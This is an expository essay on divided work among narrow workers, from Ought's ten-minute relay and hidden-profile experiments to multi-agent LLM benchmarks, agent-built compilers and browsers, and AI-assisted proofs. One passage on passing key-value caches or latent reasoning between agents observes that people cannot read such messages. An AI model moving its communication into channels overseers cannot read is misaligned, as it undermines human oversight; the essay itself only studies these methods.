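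Each player could see the whole puzzle and everything earlier players had left, unlike a worker in a strict page-at-a-time scheme. The relay therefore tested the effect of short turns but not the effect of hiding context from workers.

### Four solutions in 48 hours

In all, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours and solved four. The four solutions took 30, 40, 70 and 100 minutes, while one person working alone was estimated to need 27, 24, 30 and 60 minutes. The total was 240 minutes, about 1.7 times the estimated 141. If all the extra time was spent catching up, players lost about four minutes of each ten-minute turn.

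This ratio makes the relay look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out the 36 puzzles that nobody solved, which took up 44 of the 48 hours. Counting all 48 hours gives 12 hours for each of the four solutions, about 20 times the average solo estimate. But that comparison is too harsh, because fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer and so stopped within 50 minutes, when somebody working alone might not have finished either. On another unsolved puzzle, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. Nobody can calculate a fair ratio from these results, because Ought didn't have people attempt all 40 puzzles alone.

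### Forty-one players and one wrong line

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about pandigital step numbers. These numbers contain every digit from 0 to 9, and each digit differs from the next by one, as in 9876543210. The players made a lot of progress, but their program still had a bug when the last player stopped. The program used a row of true-or-false flags to record which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to "false". It would probably have missed 9876543210, because the 9 appears only at the start.

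To see that the line was wrong, a player had to know what the puzzle required and how the rest of the program used the flags. Ought thought that was difficult in ten minutes with a program of that size. It would have been easier to discover that the program had a bug. The only pandigital step number with ten digits or fewer is 9876543210, so a correct program would count one and this program would probably have counted none. Checking the program's count against the right one takes little knowledge of the whole program, like the worked example that could have saved Mars Climate Orbiter, but it doesn't show which line to change.

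One player later said that the relay felt like returning to a project of their own after a break. Sometimes they opened a ten-page document that described everything people had tried but didn't say what to do next. A few times they spent the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. For example, someone else had already worked out that one puzzle needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

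Players began to mark their notes with square brackets and strikethrough to show later players what to skip. On one puzzle, some players used their turns to tidy the document and write out next steps. A reader of the results suggested reserving one turn in every few for someone who would only edit. If every fifth player were an editor, the chain would lose a fifth of its working turns. It would still gain problem-solving time overall if editing cut the time that other players spent catching up from about four minutes to less than about 2.7.

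### Judging one step of an argument

Ought next had people work in trees of sub-tasks, with each person seeing only one sub-task. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), it had hoped to gather substantial evidence on whether factored cognition was feasible. By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on its experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week. By then Ought had switched from having them break down tasks to having them break down the job of checking an expert's work.

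In one experiment, Ought (2020) wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The judgements were no better than chance when the argument contained only the main claim, but they were better than chance when it had one or two levels of supporting claims, because people could sometimes spot an implausible step in an argument for a false claim.

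Narrow workers are well suited to checking arguments. An argument for a false claim must have at least one bad step, and the person who receives that step may be able to reject it without seeing the others. The relay's bad line was harder to catch because it was wrong only in relation to the rest of the program.

However, somebody had to read the review and construct the argument first, just as the honest debater in OpenAI's experiment had to see the whole image. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged problems with the method. It lists a technical report on this experiment among its work on factored cognition, but it doesn't seem to have published similar results for trees of people who had to produce answers. When Owain Evans, who had helped with the relay, announced the film-review results, a reader asked what had happened to the programme and what that implied for schemes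 like iterated amplification.

### A wheel that got faster

In Lille in 2018, Maxime Derex and colleagues set a task that suited short turns much better. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. The participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. The researchers paid participants partly according to how well their successor did.

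The wheel's speed depends on how easily it turns and how good a start it gets. Weights near the centre make it easier to turn, because a weight of mass m at a distance r from the axle adds mr² to the wheel's resistance to turning. Moving a weight from the innermost position, at 6.5 centimetres, to the outermost, at 37.3 centimetres, multiplies its contribution by about 33. But putting more weight at the top and on the downhill side gives the wheel a better start, so the fastest arrangement balances the two effects.

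On each participant's last attempt, the wheel's average speed was 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain and 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so after 25 attempts the chains had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap between the first person's speed and the maximum. After their own attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Scores on this test of understanding did not improve along the chain. The first people averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last 4.5, where guessing would give about 3.3.

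Two arrangements can form about 430 million different messages, not counting the speeds. That is only about four times the 10⁸ that Christiano felt fairly safe about testing, so people can pass on progress through a very narrow interface.

### When players passed on a theory

In another 14 chains, participants also wrote an explanation of up to 340 characters for the next person. The explanations made little difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 people who received one, 15 read only about keeping the weights near the centre, 17 read only about where to put more weight for a good start, six read about both, and 18 received something irrelevant.

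People who had read about one factor tended to try only wheels that fitted it. They did better on test questions about that factor and worse on those about the other. The gains and losses cancelled out here because there were only two factors. With ten factors, a note that drew attention to one could do much more harm. Ought's players wanted fuller and clearer notes, but a clear note can stop its reader from looking elsewhere.

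Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, dispute the claim that understanding didn't improve. They ran 18 chains of five people in Gothenburg, all of whom passed on explanations, and the wheels again got faster. The explanations improved from the first person to the fourth. Better explanations went with faster wheels, but scores on the test with pairs of wheels did not. They conclude that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. They add that participants already had some knowledge of how objects move.

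This is a good reason to doubt that the Lille participants learned nothing. But wheels also improved in the Lille chains that passed on no explanations, so a chain can make progress without anyone putting a theory into words. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, likewise reports that copying successful solutions selectively is enough for progress, although teaching and language help.

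The wheel's builders had an advantage over the relay's programmers because they saw the whole wheel's speed after each attempt, so they could keep a change that helped without knowing why. The programmers learned only whether an answer was right. Project Euler rejects a program whether it has one bad line or is wrong throughout, so the 41 players couldn't tell from the website how close they were. Trial and error works well in short turns when each trial gives a score and a small change can raise it.

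Using a technique without knowing why it works also depends on conditions staying the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that if the materials or surroundings change, people often need to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it. The old Fogbank recipe failed for this reason after cleaning methods improved.

### Facts that stay with one person

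Groups can also reach the wrong answer when they have all the facts they need and are free to talk, a problem psychologists call a hidden profile. In an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. Three judges all know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Each judge therefore prefers B, and B wins 3–0 if they vote without pooling their facts. If they put all their facts in one list, they can see that A is better.

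In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83 per cent of the groups chose him. In other groups, each member read all four of his bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group had all eight between them. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose him, even though the researchers had warned members that others might know things they didn't.

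Discussion sometimes made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, 61 per cent of students preferred a weaker candidate before they talked and 75 per cent did afterwards. Stasser and Titus argue that people mention facts that support their existing preference, and that a fact is more likely to come up if several people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of n such people does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3, a fact all four members know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact only one knows has a 30 per cent chance.

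Later experiments found the same problem. In a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that three-person groups spent more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, but only the facts known to one member affected the quality of the decision.

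None of this requires tacit knowledge, since every fact in these experiments was already in writing. Stasser and Titus took the written descriptions away before the discussion, so the students argued from memory. A scheme for narrow workers could avoid much of the problem by having each worker pass on the facts instead of a verdict. Together, the three candidates' descriptions contained only 48 items, which might fit on a page or two. With thousands of facts, workers would have to leave most of them out, and a worker who knows only part of the problem can't easily tell which facts will matter to the others.

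The procedure also makes a difference. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that members shared more information in structured discussions, when they cooperated, and when the task had an answer they could show to be correct. Even when Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, let people take notes and told them that one candidate was best, only 23 of 44 groups chose correctly. In online groups of between 4 and 32 people, larger groups shared more facts but found it harder to clear up misunderstandings, and people in medium-sized groups did best.

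### Strangers and practised teams

Most of these participants were new to the task, and many were new to each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three try to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups in which at least two people already knew each other did best. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Familiarity may therefore help most when knowledge is divided among a team's members, as it would be among narrow workers.

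The relay's players could program, and some came from Ought and OpenAI, but they had hardly any practice at working in ten-minute turns. The 48 hours amount to 288 turns, an average of fewer than three per player, and a few people did much of the work. Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than individuals on this kind of puzzle. It couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the players or the software caused the trouble, and decided not to continue the project.

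A team that had worked through several hundred puzzles might have agreed to keep a standard page of notes and test every program on a small case. With such tests, the 41 players could have noticed their bug within the first hour or two. They would still have had to find the bad line, and a practised player might do that faster mainly by learning to understand a whole program in ten minutes. Ought's players never had enough practice to get that good, but developers can give AI agents thousands of practice turns.

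## Whether AI agents with separate contexts lose what one agent would keep

AI agents allow a cleaner test of divided work than people do. Ought's relay players differed in skill, and Ought didn't measure how each would have done alone. Copies of one AI model have identical skills, and researchers can give them the same facts and count every token they use. If a team of copies does worse than one copy given the same total number of tokens, the team must have lost something by dividing the work or used too many tokens on coordination.

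Developers divide work among agents in three main ways. A lead agent can delegate to helpers, a series of sessions can continue one job using note files, or several agents can work on the same code at once.

| Arrangement | What passes between agents | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent with helpers | A description of the task, then a short report | Most of what the helper read, and its reasons for leaving things out |
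| Series of sessions | Notes and the work so far | Anything the last session noticed but didn't write down |
| Parallel agents on one code base | Finished code, test results and claims on tasks | Why each agent chose its design, and what it is about to change |

### One agent against a team on the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect a loss. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent would have in front of it, and M the messages that a team makes out of C. Then

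I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of ten documents can't reveal more about the answer than the documents themselves, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the documents. Real models aren't ideal readers, and they may miss a fact in a long text that they would have noticed in a summary. The inequality also assumes that one agent could have read all of C. If helpers read more than fits in one context, their reports may tell the lead agent things it could not have learned alone.

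Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of a certain museum. They used four models, including two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and capped the number of tokens that a single agent or a whole team could spend on thinking. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Design | What each worker receives | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
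|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The whole question | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | One step of a plan, and earlier workers' messages | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | One subtask | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Roles, such as solver and sceptic | The whole question | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | The whole question | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble, with a judge | The whole question | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With 10,000 tokens, the teams whose workers all had the whole question nearly caught up with the single agent, but the teams that split the question did not. This suggests that splitting the question does more harm than using several agents. These results are averages, and individual models differed. On the harder set of questions, one DeepSeek model answered 41.7 per cent correctly alone and at most 36.0 per cent in any team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in a debate than alone.

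Tran and Kiela also compared the reasoning of a single agent and a sequential team, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. On 23 of those 124 questions, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. On the rest, the team never wrote the right answer. It considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent, but drifted from the conditions in the question. The team also wrote about twice as much, so its failures weren't due to too little reasoning.

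When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the text's tokens with random ones, the sequential team beat the single agent, perhaps because working in steps helped it pick out the useful parts. When they only added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent still did better.

### Financial research and Minecraft

The questions in that experiment didn't require agents to use tools or look anything up. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9 per cent and teams with a lead agent scored 63.1 per cent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8 per cent and the teams scored between 17.0 and 34.6 per cent.

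Financial research is easy to split among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows the news, and neither needs to know much about the other's findings until the end. In Minecraft, by contrast, each move depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful. The team had all the knowledge it needed but wasted its turns on messages.

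Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total number of turns, but the teams used between 58 and 515 per cent more tokens, so the financial result does not compare them at equal amounts of computation. The same problem affects Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, in which a lead agent with helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test of research questions. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores on a test of finding obscure facts online, so much of the team's advantage may have come from reading more.

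Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents. Teams whose members worked without any contact did worst, succeeding on 37.0 per cent of tasks, against 46.6 per cent for single agents. Every kind of team did slightly worse than single agents at repairing real software, where single agents already solved about half the problems, though each model attempted only 20 problems. Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent gets more than about 45 per cent right. If that pattern still holds, teams help less now that single agents are much better.

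### When the facts arrive in pieces

A single agent can also do badly when it is given all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) divided complete instructions into short pieces and revealed at most one per turn. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will probably give three hours.

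Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when the instructions came in pieces. When models got the same pieces as a single list, they kept 95.1 per cent of their original score, so dividing the instructions had lost little information. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. Their best attempts were about 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The problem appeared even when the instructions were split into just two pieces.

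Laban and Hayashi then tried repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 59.1 per cent without the reminder and 76.6 with it, but a fresh copy given only a list of the pieces scored 90.9. The original agent had the same facts as the fresh copy, along with its own earlier mistakes. A new session can therefore do better if its notes contain every fact that matters. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at dropping a wrong guess.

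Teams of AI agents can miss facts that their members have in writing. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden-profile experiments to AI agents in a test called HiddenBench. A single agent can solve each problem when given all the facts, so a team that gets one wrong has failed to pool them. According to *Consilience* (2026), the test covered 65 problems and 15 models, and teams kept agreeing on wrong answers. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling facts. Unlike Stasser and Titus's students, the agents had their facts in front of them throughout, so forgetting can't explain their failures.

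### Choices that nobody writes down

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that developers shouldn't build teams of agents. Cognition co-founder Walden Yan compares dividing a programming task to a game of telephone in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple phone game. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, explains that two agents each built part of the game without seeing the other's work, and the parts didn't match. Giving both agents the full task didn't solve the problem.

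Even an agent that sees the full task has to make choices the task doesn't specify. An agent that draws a bird also chooses a style, and may not report that choice because it doesn't treat it as a decision. Yan says parallel agents make such implicit choices about style, unusual cases and code. His remedy, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is to share an agent's full record of work instead of single messages. Those records would include many of these choices, but an agent that reads all of them is no longer a narrow worker.

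Yan also thought that people were better than agents at telling each other what matters most. That takes intelligence, because the speaker has to work out what the listener is missing. Better models might therefore lose less information when they communicate in the same way. Cognition has since changed its mind about some kinds of team, and announced in April that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one agent still writes all the code while others review it or give advice, so the choices that have to fit together stay in one context.

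Cognition's review agent starts without the context of the agent that wrote the code. According to the blog gu-log, it finds about two bugs in each proposed change, and roughly 58 per cent of them are severe. Starting fresh may help because an agent rereading its own code can see what it meant to write instead of what it wrote. The figures don't show how much this helps, because they don't include a reviewer that had the writing agent's context.

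### A million moves without a mistake

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. An agent that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and practically no chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves for 20.

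Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle by using fresh agents for every move. Several agents chose each move independently, and the system accepted a move once it was a set number of votes ahead. Suppose each agent is right with probability p, and all those that are wrong choose the same wrong move. If a move needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the wrong one wins is

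1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

If each agent is right 99 per cent of the time and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The chance of even one mistake in the whole puzzle is then about 1 per cent. The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent, and voting can't correct a move that nearly all of them get wrong.

This is an impressive result for narrow workers, and a single long session would have failed. But Meyerson and colleagues gave the workers the method in advance, and they acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. For an even number of disks, a player can solve it by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same puzzle and also includes a strategy in its instructions.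 In its strictest version, each agent sees only the current position, which keeps earlier mistakes out of its context.

People can find the rule by solving the puzzle with three disks and noticing that the smallest one moves every other turn. They have to compare several moves to see this, so a worker who sees only one position can't. A worker who received a record of all seven moves might notice it immediately, and one such worker would be enough, since the others could then follow the rule a million times. The experiment shows that a team can reliably carry out a long procedure, as Ought had argued was possible in principle, but it doesn't test whether the team could have invented one.

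### A compiler written in two thousand sessions

Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler from scratch. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 separate sessions and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. They had no internet access and no lead agent, and they could communicate only through files.

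Each session began with no memory of the project. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on progress. An agent read the notes, claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. When stuck on a bug, an agent often listed the approaches that had failed, a kind of knowledge that is normally lost when the person who has it leaves.

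The agents still lost a good deal between sessions:

- They spent significant time at the start of each session finding their way around.
- They often wrote code for something the compiler could already do, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates.
- Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that rejected such changes, but the problem never went away completely.
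- When they began compiling Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work.

Carlini solved the last problem by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed when combined, and the agents needed another method to find those pairs.

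Naur's compiler also lost its structure as later programmers added to it, but that took years. Carlini's compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, within two weeks. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and the compiler itself was well below the quality an expert would produce. Nobody gave one agent the same budget and a continuous memory, so it isn't clear how much of these problems came from the breaks between sessions and how much from the model's own limits.

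Carlini also oversaw the project as a whole. He put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment, noticed what the agents were getting wrong, and found a way to divide the Linux job when they could not.

### A browser written by workers who couldn't see the plan

Cursor, which makes programming software, hid more of the project from its workers. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week. The agents first coordinated through a shared file, and 20 of them did only as much work as two or three because they kept waiting for each other. Changing how the file worked sped them up, but they still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

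In the final design described in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a planning agent is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the code, knows nothing of the larger system and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that set the task. This is close to a narrow interface, except that the workers can read the rest of the code.

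Besides the result, the report includes the worker's concerns, its findings, and any departures from the instructions. Boisjoly could have recorded his unease about the cold seals in such a report, though a planner would still have had to act on it. Lin also had agents rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, which avoids producing a document like the ten-page one that Ought's players had to read. Even so, Lin found that the agents needed occasional fresh starts because they drifted or developed tunnel vision.

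Several of the worst problems began with the people who wrote the instructions. They asked the agents to implement the published browser standards, and the agents spent their time on obscure features that hardly anyone uses. They assumed the browser should be reasonably fast, but had to say so and enforce time limits before the agents took speed into account. An early version's structure could never have supported a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for this, but experienced browser engineers might have noticed the problem without being told.

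The planners may have helped more than the number of workers did. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agent teams building web applications, likewise concludes that how agents interact matters as well as how many there are. It found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but it measured only effort and did not measure what the agents failed to pass on.

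Projects like these are no longer unusual. In November 2026 Amazon released a program that imitates its own cloud services, so that developers can test software without paying for an account. Willison (2026) reports that a very large group of agents wrote it, making 29,684 recorded changes in the first three weeks. But compilers, browsers and cloud services already existed, so the agents had learned a great deal about such programs in training and could check their work against published standards or a working original. They could manage with little communication partly because each agent already knew, or could look up, so much of the design.

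### Passing on internal states instead of text

Agents that run on the same model don't have to communicate in words. As a model reads, it calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each of its layers. It stores these in a cache and uses them to produce each new token. When one agent sends another a text message, the second agent has to calculate new keys and values from the words. If it receives the first agent's cache instead, it can continue as though it had read everything the first agent read, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains. *Agent Primitives* (2026) does this by joining the first agent's cache to the second agent's instructions and renumbering the positions. It uses copies of one model because a different model's keys and values wouldn't be compatible.

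A cache is much larger than the text it is made from. A model that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 40 layers has 81,920 numbers for every token, while the token itself is one choice from perhaps 150,000, which takes only about 17 bits to specify. But a copy of the same model that reads the same text will calculate practically the same numbers, so a cache made from ordinary text saves time without adding information to the full transcript.

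When a model chooses a word, the text it passes on leaves out the alternatives it considered. A translation model might find "mind" and "wit" almost equally likely for the French "esprit", but the reader sees only the word it chose. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method called CIPHER, which sends a weighted average of the possible words instead. Another method, LatentMAS, lets an agent do some of its reasoning without producing words and also passes on the cache from that reasoning. People can't read such messages, which matters for safety.

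The gains from passing caches instead of text have so far been moderate. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that passing caches consistently improves accuracy over text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming, with no extra training. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) send a compressed summary of what the receiving model lacks. In early experiments with agents that had read different things, this increased the number of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and a more lenient score by 7.5 per cent, and was 8.5 times as fast as text. The improvement may come partly from sending more information and partly from sending it in a better form. Comparing a cache with the sender's complete transcript would separate the two effects.

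Other methods send much less than the whole cache. *KVMARK* describes one that keeps only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication* describes one that sends the contents of a single layer. If agents can work well from such a small part, a good written summary might also preserve most of what they need.

An AI agent can in principle hand over a job more completely than a person can. A year on a project changes a transport planner's brain, and nobody can copy it for her successor. An agent's weights normally stay the same while it works, so everything it has gained from the project is in its context or its files. Another copy of the agent could receive all of it, but in practice a year's work would be far too long for one context, and the agent would have to leave most of it out.

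## Whether discoveries in mathematics and science can be made in pieces

People already knew how to write compilers and browsers when AI agents built theirs, but mathematics has problems that nobody has solved. It also separates three jobs that are often mixed together in other subjects: finding a proof, checking that each step follows, and understanding why the result is true. Narrow workers might manage one of these jobs and fail at another.

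### Twenty-seven people and 800 comments

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public. He wanted people to post ideas as they had them instead of going away to polish them, and hoped for a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard". The experiment became known as Polymath.

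Gowers chose a problem that resembles noughts and crosses. It concerns strings of n digits, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. A template such as 1x3x gives a "line" of three strings, 1131, 1232 and 1333, when x is replaced by 1, 2 and 3 in turn. There are 3ⁿ strings and 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ lines, so the two-digit strings form a grid of nine squares with seven lines (only one diagonal counts). According to the density Hales–Jewett theorem, for any fixed fraction δ greater than 0, however small, every set containing at least that fraction of the strings must contain a complete line if n is large enough. Furstenberg and Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

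Gowers and Nielsen (2009), in *Massively collaborative mathematics*, report that 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, totaling some 170,000 words, in 37 days. The group found the proof and later published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath. It was also the first proof to show how large n has to be.

The average comment was about 212 words long, which would fit on a narrow worker's page. But anyone could read all the other comments, and at 250 words a minute the whole discussion takes about 11 hours to read. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The Polymath Project*, found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the content, that almost everyone contributed something influential, and that leadership mattered. A few regulars could probably follow the entire argument while others supplied single ideas. Polymath therefore divided the work of finding a proof while letting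 everyone see the whole problem.

### Passing one number between groups

A later Polymath project came closer to using narrow interfaces. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, led a group that set out to reduce this number. Zhang's argument had three stages:

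1. An estimate of how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders in division gives a number, ϖ.
2. A larger ϖ allows a smaller k, where k is the number of terms that a pattern needs before it must contain two primes infinitely often.
3. The width of the narrowest suitable pattern with k terms is the gap between primes.

The pattern n, n + 2, n + 6 is suitable, but n, n + 2, n + 4 is not, because one of its terms is always divisible by 3. Someone who knew only k could search for narrow patterns by computer without following the difficult analysis behind ϖ. The group raised ϖ from 1/1168 to almost 7/600, which cut k from 3.5 million to 632 and the gap to 4,680.

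James Maynard and Tao, working independently, then each found a better method for the second stage, and Maynard reduced the gap to 600. A second round of Polymath combined the two approaches and reduced it to 246. The group was very good at improving an argument that was already divided into parts and had a number to measure progress, like the people in Lille who made their wheels faster. The two biggest changes of method came from individuals, though two cases are not enough to show that a group couldn't have found them.

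Another Polymath group produced a partial result that nobody could complete for years. In 2010 it worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns infinite sequences of +1 and −1. The group showed that it would be enough to solve a version about sequences with a particular multiplicative structure, but then got stuck. In 2015 Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, commented there that some of Tao's recent work looked related to the problem. Tao at first thought the resemblance was superficial, but soon used it, along with the group's result, to prove the conjecture. A short comment was enough because Tao already knew both subjects.

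### Alpöge and Claude

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the function ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. According to the hypothesis, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½, apart from some easily explained exceptions. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a simple formula. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is less than √x log x/(8π) for all x above 2,657. For x equal to a trillion, the error would be less than 1.1 million, out of about 37.6 billion primes.

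Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November.

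One of Claude's ideas concerned a difference between whole numbers and polynomials. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for polynomials. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on functions that are zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because counting repeated zeros involves something like differentiation, and there is no useful way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain with √X links, or a million links if X is a trillion.

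Alpöge, as quoted by Mowshowitz, doesn't say how many sessions or agents Claude used. The finished proof was far too long for one context, so Claude must have written it in pieces, but the ideas may have come from a few long sessions with Alpöge. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a journalist's description of months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, and a number theorist's comment that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know that much, but a model can learn it in training, and such a model isn't a narrow worker even when each of its sessions is short.

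An earlier result is better documented. In August 2026 Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it proved instead that at least 67.2 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann expected, up from 41.6 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* describes two sessions in which Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it coordinated about 60 subagents. That looks like a lead agent with helpers rather than a group of strangers working as equals. Anthropic says Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

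### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI used many more agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians showed in September 2026 that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time.

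Shepherd (2026) reports in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that the successful agents took 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to write it in a form a computer could check. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work. Groups of agents explored different variants of the problem. One group found a result about the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid, and OpenAI fed this result back into the search. Another AI system combined insights from different groups.

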